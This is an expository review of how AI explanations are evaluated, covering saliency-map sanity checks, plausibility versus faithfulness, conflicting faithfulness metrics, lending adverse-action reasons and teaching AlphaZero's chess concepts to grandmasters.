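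When the network had found no vehicle in the original image, blurring tended not to change its answer. In their written comments, 83% of the participants without explanations mentioned this, but only 12.5% of those with ordinary saliency maps did. Participants who had maps for every image mostly described reading each map, and Im and colleagues think this may have kept them from noticing the pattern across images. The groups are too small to confirm this, but something similar may have happened in the experiments on apartment prices.

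## Convincing explanations that do not describe the model

A saliency map for a photo of a bird usually highlights the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods keep highlighting the bird even when the network can no longer recognise one. Most viewers would nonetheless take the highlighting as a sign that the map shows what the network used.

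The simplest kind of map shows the gradient. For each pixel, this is the rate at which the network's score for a category would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. For a model with two inputs and the formula w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is just the pair of weights (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>), so it changes whenever the weights do. For a deep network, software finds the gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. The resulting maps often look like scattered dots, and researchers have developed several alternatives:

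- **Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradients for a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarse map of regions.
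- **Guided Backpropagation** sets negative values to zero while working backwards.
- **Guided GradCAM** multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

Guided Backpropagation produces more attractive maps than the plain gradient. But Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these maps are not better in any clear sense, because nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

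### Replacing what the network learned

A network's weights store everything it learns in training, so Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. They computed a map for the same image before and after the replacement and compared the two. A network with random weights gives meaningless answers, so a map that describes how the trained network reached its answer should change a great deal.

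They ran the test in two ways. In one, they randomised the layers in order, starting with the one nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photos, this took 17 stages. In the other, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the rest. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

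In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps still look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how images relate to those labels. In the paper's example, an explanation that stayed the same after the diagnoses attached to CT scans were shuffled would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to the right diagnosis.

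| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Changed substantially | Changed, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | The bird remained recognisable, but positive and negative values were scrambled | The digit remained visible, but many values changed sign |
| Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM | Barely changed | Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit |

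The results for Integrated Gradients depend on whether the comparison between maps takes account of sign. A pixel's value is positive if the pixel counted towards the category and negative if it counted against it. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, the correlation between the original and the new map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the two maps remained similar. Many displays show only the size of each value, so a person would see much the same bird before and after the randomisation.

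*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, notes that only two of the methods fully passed. It also notes that some metrics clearly separated maps that looked very similar.

### Why a map that ignores the weights can look right

Some of these methods include the input image itself in the map. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The background pixels in the digit pictures have a value of zero, so the map is blank there and shows the shape of the digit whatever the model's weights are.

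The structure of image networks has a similar effect. Most of them contain small filters that slide across the image and combine neighbouring pixels. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single filter and found that its gradient map mostly shows edges. A row of pixels is enough to illustrate this. Suppose the filter computes

−1 × (pixel to the left) + 2 × (the pixel) − 0.5 × (pixel to the right)

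at every position, and the network adds up all the positive results and ignores the negative ones. These weights are arbitrary. The row is dark on the left, with a brightness of 1, and bright on the right, with a brightness of 5:

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter result | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

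The row continues at the same brightness on both sides. Far from the edge, all the filter results are positive, so every pixel has the same gradient, 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The only negative result is at the edge, and because the network discards it, the pixels around it have different gradients from the rest. Other weights would give other numbers, and some would show no edge. But wherever the brightness is uniform, the gradient is uniform, so any visible pattern must appear where the brightness changes. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but did not prove it.

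Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who showed that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even for a network with random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An outline of a bird includes the beak and wings, which a person would use to identify it, so a viewer can easily conclude that the network used them too. The researchers call this a risk of confirmation bias.

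The error would matter most when the network relies on something unexpected. For example, Colin and colleagues' network distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. An edge-like map would outline the animal, so a viewer would probably conclude that the network was using the animal's ears or muzzle and miss its reliance on the background.

### Objections to the test

The first objection came before the full paper, in response to early results that Adebayo and others had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) with maps of digits from a network whose layers they had randomised one after another. They argued that the signs matter. With signed values, Integrated Gradients passes the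 test it had seemed to fail. In response, the full paper reported comparisons with and without signs. Both sides were partly right, because Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, but a person may not be able to see that it does.

Yona and Greenfeld instead criticized the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for an untrained network may well do so too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights. Photos with one large object in the centre have the same problem.

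The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network looks for and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one task, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group (which included espresso) and ignore the object from the other. The network's accuracy was about 77%. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photos for an untrained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

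This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the network's weights, even though the method fails the original test. The method is still unreliable for ordinary photos, where its maps for trained and untrained networks look alike and a viewer cannot tell whether training made any difference. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the corrected test may be too weak to be of much use, because both methods pass it and it gives no reason to prefer either.

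Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can do well on the test simply by being noisy. One of the measures of similarity, called SSIM, is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It depends on the covariance of the two maps, or how far their values rise and fall together. Two maps of unrelated random dots have an expected covariance of zero. If they also have the same average brightness, the score comes to

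C / (σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + C)

where σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> are the variances of the maps and C is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and a constant of 0.001, for example, the score is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 0.01. Since the test rewards low similarity, a program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an almost perfect result. An edge detector ignores the network just as completely, but it fails. So the test can catch explanations that ignore the model and look convincing, but not ones that ignore it and look like static. This may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well, because its maps resemble noise.

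Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after a network's weights are randomised. When researchers randomise a network from the top, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a correct map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer often had little effect on the outputs, so a correct map should hardly change either.

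Binder and colleagues use both arguments to explain a conflict they had already observed between the test and occlusion, another measure of faithfulness. Occlusion covers the parts of an image that a map ranks as most important, here with patches from a blurred copy, and measures how far the network's output falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three when the weights are random. This is only limited evidence in its favour, because the outlines of objects matter to most image classifiers, so an edge detector might do fairly well on occlusion too.

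Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes a variant that averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a new method for explaining how close together a model places two inputs, such as photos of a bee and a fly. Randomising from the top gave maps whose correlation with the original was between −0.24 and 0.28, low enough to count as a pass. But shuffling the weights of the fourth layer alone gave a correlation of 0.92. That figure alone doesn't show whether the method is insensitive to the layer or the layer has little effect on the model, as Binder and colleagues' argument would suggest.

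Some researchers conclude too much when a method passes a randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports correlations below 0.5 for its own maps and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". A low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among the inputs, calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. They do seem insufficient, as the random dots prove, but passing them is not always necessary, because a method shouldn't have to produce a new map when the randomised network still gives nearly the same outputs.

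### Why approval is poor evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should distinguish plausibility from faithfulness when they design and evaluate explanations. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this could be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

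Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgments of how good an explanation is. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparisons with explanations that people have written or marked up as correct. These show how a person would decide the case, whereas a faithful explanation of a mistaken model should look wrong.

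They also reject tests of whether explanations help people make better decisions. Their example is a fictional program that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. When the classifier is right, the program highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Suppose the classifier sorts 100 reviews into two categories and gets 80 right. A user who overrules it whenever she sees highlighted punctuation will get all 100 right, even though she learns nothing from the highlights about how the classifier works. The program would do very well in an application-grounded evaluation, although its explanations are completely unfaithful.

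One part of their argument is slightly too strong, because people can judge faithfulness when they have built the model to work in a known way, as Yona and Greenfeld tried to do with their espresso and baboon. Such judgments are reliable because people know how the model works, not because the explanation appeals to them.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had drawn a similar distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows, so a descriptive decision tree would be the tree that agrees with the model most often. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit its readers. This category is broader than plausibility because it includes simplification. Cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 makes it persuasive in this sense, even if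 the shorter tree is no closer to what readers expected. Persuasive explanations may therefore be easier to understand without being easier to believe, or the reverse.

Herman is mainly concerned with how evaluating explanations on people affects a whole field. Researchers publish the methods that score best in user studies, and others copy them. If people prefer explanations that match their expectations, each generation of methods will match those expectations a little better and may describe the models a little worse, without anyone intending it. Herman offered no data for this, but the history of saliency maps fits it fairly well. Adebayo and colleagues report that visual appeal often guided the development of these methods, and some of the most attractive ones were among the least sensitive to the model.

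One of Herman's remedies is to work in two steps. Researchers would first produce the most accurate explanation they can and evaluate it without people, then simplify it and test the result on readers. The other is to write people's expectations into the formula that the explanation has to minimise, as a penalty:

C × Σ (user's expected output − explanation's output)<sup>2</sup>

C is a number between 0 and 1 representing how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. At 0 the penalty disappears, and as C rises, the explanation moves towards what users already believed. For the bank that rejects people by postcode, a high value would favour the false rule about late payments. Anyone can see how much accuracy the designers have given up for agreement with users, but Herman admits that the formula would miss any preference nobody thought to include.

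### Three explanations of one loan rule

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way. A complete list of a network's weights and multiplications is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is useless to a reader. A small example shows how this case differs from a plausible falsehood and how each performs on a simulation test.

Suppose that a model approves a loan if and only if the applicant's income is at least 30,000. Ten people apply:

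| Applicant | Income | Owns a home | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | No | Reject |
| 2 | 17,000 | No | Reject |
| 3 | 21,000 | No | Reject |
| 4 | 25,000 | No | Reject |
| 5 | 29,000 | No | Reject |
| 6 | 31,000 | No | Approve |
| 7 | 36,000 | Yes | Approve |
| 8 | 44,000 | Yes | Approve |
| 9 | 58,000 | Yes | Approve |
| 10 | 75,000 | Yes | Approve |

Home ownership matches approval for everyone except applicant 6. The model ignores it.

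Three groups of readers each get a different explanation of a model and predict its answers. The first group reads that the model approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000. The second gets the same rule as thousands of lines of arithmetic that no one can follow, so its members have to guess. The third reads that the model approves homeowners. All three groups then predict the answers again on data in which every homeowner has become a tenant and every tenant a homeowner, while incomes stay the same.

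| Explanation | True of the model | Readers understand it | Correct predictions | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approves incomes of at least 30,000" | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unreadable listing of the same rule | Yes | No | 5 of 10 (on average) | 5 of 10 (on average) |
| "Approves homeowners" | No | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's answers stay the same after the change because nobody's income has changed. But readers who believe the rule about homeowners are now right only about applicant 6. They wrongly predict a rejection for applicants 7 to 10 and an approval for applicants 1 to 5.

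Only the first explanation is both faithful and understood by readers. The second is just as faithful, but readers do not understand it, while they understand the third as well as the first even though it is not faithful. Neither comprehension nor faithfulness therefore guarantees the other, though the two may still be correlated in practice. For instance, if researchers usually simplify explanations by leaving things out, the easiest explanations to understand will tend to be the least faithful.

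By contrast, readers can use an explanation to predict the model only if they understand the explanation and it is accurate about the model's behaviour, at least for the cases in the test. The listing fails because readers cannot understand it. They can understand the rule about homeowners, which is accurate for the original applicants but not after the change.

The change exposed the false rule only because it affected home ownership. If the researchers had altered the applicants' ages instead, readers given the false rule would still have scored 9 out of 10. A counterfactual test can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful only if researchers choose changes that separate the stated reason from the real one, which is hard when they don't know the real one.

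No test of this kind can detect some differences in how models reason. Suppose a second model divides each income by 12 and approves anyone with at least 2,500 a month. It gives the same answer as the first model for every possible applicant, so no set of predictions can show which of the two processes an explanation describes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many evaluations rely on the unstated assumption that two models give the same answers if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is false here, although the difference between the models is harmless. It would matter more if one model read the applicant's income and the other worked it out from a protected characteristic that happened to determine it.

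### Simulatability as a kind of faithfulness

Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, follow Chen and colleagues in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness rather than a separate criterion. On this view, an explanation is faithful if some predictor, which can be any program, can use it to work out the model's outputs. The same test measures simulatability if the predictor has to be a person or a language model acting as a judge.

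This definition fits the loan example. A computer could run the unreadable listing and predict every answer, so the listing is faithful even though people can't use it to do the same. But if people can predict every answer from an explanation alone, then some predictor can, so the explanation must be faithful. The two criteria are therefore not fully independent, because an explanation can't be both simulatable and unfaithful.

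But the definition replaces faithfulness with fidelity. It counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that someone could recover the model's outputs from it, even if it doesn't describe how the model produced them. On the original ten applicants, the rule about homeowners would count as 90% faithful, although the model doesn't use home ownership. Hong and Roth themselves need the distinction, because they study whether explanations that may not be strictly faithful can still help people predict a model's outputs.

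Jacovi and Goldberg's paper has a similar tension, because it rules out human judgment in tests of faithfulness but lists forward simulation by people among the existing ways to measure fidelity. The two statements are compatible if people in a simulation test carry out the explanation, as a computer runs a program, rather than judge it. But people do this less reliably than computers, so a low score may result from the reader's mistakes rather than a flaw in the explanation.

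So comprehension is "orthogonal" to faithfulness, but simulatability is not, even in its later sense. A researcher who wants to know about faithfulness should measure it separately, because Colin and colleagues found that a standard faithfulness score did not predict which maps helped people, which suggests that neither measurement can replace the other.

### Which faithfulness?

Measuring faithfulness separately raises another problem, because there are many measures and they can disagree. Binder and colleagues had found one such conflict, between randomised weights and occlusion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures based on changing the input can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

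- **Infidelity** treats an attribution as a prediction of how far the model's score will fall when someone changes an input, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better, because the important inputs should support the score by themselves.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes those inputs and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better, because the model should need them.

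In their example, a model with four inputs gives a score of 20. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations, here labelled A, B and C, assign different numbers to the inputs. For each explanation, the last two measures use the two inputs with the highest numbers.

| Explanation | Numbers for the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
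|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly matches the fall in score when each of the four inputs is removed alone, so its infidelity is zero. But the score is only 1 when the model has just A's top two inputs, so A is the worst of the three for sufficiency. Removing C's top two inputs leaves that same pair, so C does best on comprehensiveness, and each explanation is best on one measure.

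Shanklin and colleagues chose artificial numbers to produce these reversals, so the example doesn't show how often the measures disagree in practice. It does show that the three measures test different statements about the model, rather than measuring the same quantity imperfectly. An attribution could mean that the score will fall by these amounts, that these inputs are enough, or that the model needs them, and the numbers alone don't determine which. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because even if an explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, someone still has to decide what it should state. They think that decision should depend on how the explanation will be used.

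This is a better argument against complete independence than the one from simulation. If faithfulness depends on what an explanation means, and readers take it to mean something in particular, then we can't judge its faithfulness without considering the readers. Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar view in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They examined text classifiers in which one part selects some of the words and a second part classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part provably uses nothing else.

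Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that the first part could make the decision itself and encode it in the words it selects. It might select words near the beginning of a review for "positive" and words near the end for "negative", so the second part could read the decision from their position alone. They call this a Trojan explanation. The selected words would be faithful by the accepted standard, but readers would wrongly assume that their meaning had mattered.

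To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to predict the classifiers' answers from the positions of the selected words alone. The program was right 69% of the time for a classifier of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 42% of the time for a classifier that sorted news into four categories, where guessing would give 25%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifiers used the positions, only that the positions contained information about the answers. They propose that an explanation, as readers will understand it, should be true of the model.

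Under that standard, readers may determine what "approves homeowners" means, but their approval still doesn't make the explanation faithful. That depends on whether the statement is true of the model.

The choice of meaning affects lending. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with a profile the model would approve, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

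Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

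Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but like the EXPLAIN method, it would miss two bad factors when either one is enough for a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They argue that applicants should be compared with someone who only just qualified, not with an especially strong applicant, because the notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short.

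## Chess grandmasters taught concepts from AlphaZero

Most tests of explanations rely on concepts the reader already has. Loan officers can understand a rule about late payments, for example, because they know what a late payment is. But a model may depend on patterns for which people have no concept. An explanation in familiar terms would omit or misdescribe those patterns, and the alternative is to teach people the missing concept.

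Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any human. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. Its search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

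In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it trained on no human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien, but the low scores could also mean that those layers hold the same concepts in a form the detector missed.

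### Finding a concept as a direction

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations z. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which is also a list of numbers, v. Multiplying v and z item by item and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find a direction without knowing in advance what it means, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that its search considered and rejected. They look for the smallest v that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

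minimise |v<sub>1</sub>| + |v<sub>2</sub>| + … such that v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step t

Here z<sup>+</sup> comes from the preferred line and z<sup>−</sup> from the rejected one. As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the formula, so a working version needs to demand some minimum difference. Suppose that the minimum is 1 and a layer has only three numbers:

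| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, −1, 1 |

The smallest solution is v = (1/3, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 at both steps. Its second and third entries are zero because the first number is enough to separate the lines. Minimising the sum of sizes tends to produce sparse solutions like this one, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

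A plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and then the inequality is reversed. The researchers also add rejected lines that branch off from later points in the preferred line, because each extra comparison rules out some directions that fit only by chance.

The researchers searched for concepts in two layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games do. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, there were 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The raw positions varied in about the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for grandmasters), so the gap was not simply due to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games. The gap suggests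 that AlphaZero may have knowledge that human games lack, but an extra direction need not be useful knowledge. It could reflect a kind of position that strong human players understand and avoid.

### Teachability and novelty

Many of the directions found this way would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.

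The examples, called prototypes, are positions in which the same v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers wanted a student that could play chess but had not yet learned the concept, so for each concept they used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

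Any lessons from a stronger player might help a student, so for comparison the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who studied the prototypes improved much more. With 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could reach a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Filtering the concepts with this test removed 97.6% of them.

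The second filter tested whether each concept was novel. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector v from the main directions found in human games, then from those found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both.

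To favour advanced ideas, the researchers had also chosen starting positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

The novelty test compares games, which show only part of what grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be close to known ones, such as a long-term sacrifice, and may be new mainly in where and how AlphaZero applies them.

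In one of their puzzles, the grandmaster develops White's bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and stand better. Without the weakness, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but it is not standard to do so to prepare a queen sacrifice with no immediate payoff.

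### Four grandmasters

The participants were four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of a world championship title. They went through three phases:

1. They solved puzzles made from the prototypes, four for each concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations from its search.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers did not tell the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were, and the explanation consisted entirely of moves. Three players worked on three concepts each, and the fourth worked on four. All the concepts were different because the researchers could not predict which ones people could learn.

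| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, because a gain of 6 points would fit 7 of 16, not 7 of 15. "Correct" means agreeing with AlphaZero.

The players found the positions difficult even after seeing the answers, and one called an idea "something new". Another comment described a pawn break in front of White's own king as "not natural". The pawn-break puzzle illustrated the same concept as the bishop manoeuvre, and the score of the player who studied this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

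### Did they learn the concepts?

Every player improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because of its small size, but their statistics still look too favourable. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any whole-number changes that fit those counts and that total give a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The average gain would probably still be significant with this larger error, but a simpler test that counts only the rises and falls gives p = 0.11.

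The study describes no control group, such as equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts. The researchers made that comparison for the student networks but not for people, presumably because few players of this standard have the time. Without a control group, the gain could come from practice with the format or from a chance difference in difficulty between the first and second sets of puzzles.

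Players may also have learned simply to distrust the natural move. Anyone who has just seen a dozen solutions in which the obvious attack is wrong will look harder for an unusual move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players look for unusual ideas anyway and so are less open to such priming. That may be true in general, but it is less convincing for a player who missed all 12 puzzles in the first phase, when there were already unusual ideas to find.

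Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, and improved on them more than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes were therefore useful training for chess in general. If this is also true of people, some of the grandmasters' improvement was unrelated to the particular concept.

Players could also find the right move without understanding the concept. The final phase resembles forward simulation, since the player has to arrive at AlphaZero's move. But players were looking for the best move, which AlphaZero usually finds, so anyone who gets better at chess will agree with AlphaZero more often. Hase and Bansal removed such false gains by balancing a classifier's right and wrong answers, which is hardly possible with a program that makes so few mistakes. As a precaution, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) marked a correct move as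 wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study. This excludes lucky guesses, but it cannot show that a player grasped what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The researchers say that what the puzzles share is not entirely clear to them either.

They tried to interpret the concepts by mapping their connections to concepts that had human labels. The concept in the two puzzles above was linked to gaining space and to recapturing material. Such links give a rough idea of what a concept is about, but not a definition that a player could apply.

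It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero chose its moves because of these concepts. A direction that separates good lines of play from bad ones may only correlate with whatever determined the move, and several concepts may contribute to one plan. The moves are AlphaZero's own, so the players could not be misled about what the program does, but it is less certain that one concept unites four puzzles.

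### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study and, with Doshi-Velez, on the taxonomy of evaluations, has argued since at least 2022 that people need new language to understand machines. Madsen and colleagues recommend this line of work. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that each has concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share probably differ on close inspection.

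Using an old word for a machine's concept hides how it differs from the human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, to remind people that the unit probably differs from what they mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. This is a sensible precaution against the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps.

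Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in ordinary words might convey any concept, but argue that people could not do much with it. Someone who had no word for a house and had to describe one each time could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as models improve, because a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people can't yet do. Others expect the gap to close.

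New names don't always help, as the alien experiments showed. Hewitt and colleagues note that in natural language, new words survive if they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

As a demonstration, the researchers added words to a language model's vocabulary, adjusting only the numbers that represent each new word. Two of the words stood for human concepts, the length and the variety of responses, and the model's responses changed accordingly. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response. This shows that a model can use a new word. To test whether people can learn the third word's meaning, one could show them pairs of responses and ask which one the model would call good.

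Schut and colleagues taught the concepts without any words. They relied on the champions' ability to pick up a pattern from examples, which is a large part of how chess players train.

### Explanations only experts can follow

The four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. If understanding a model takes that much expertise, an explanation of it will help almost none of the people the model affects. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to understand the bank's letter without years of training in credit risk.

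Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Knowledge beyond the best human play is most likely to fall in that zone for the best human players. An amateur might fail the same puzzles because of gaps that have nothing to do with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues expect that other groups would need different teaching.

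The same explanation may be comprehensible to one group and useless to another, as Muggleton and colleagues' definition allows. The chess results cover only elite players, so they don't support a general claim that people can understand AlphaZero. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to extend human knowledge, it may be enough at first for a few experts to understand it. If people have a right to know why a model decided against them, the explanation has to use concepts they already have or can quickly learn.

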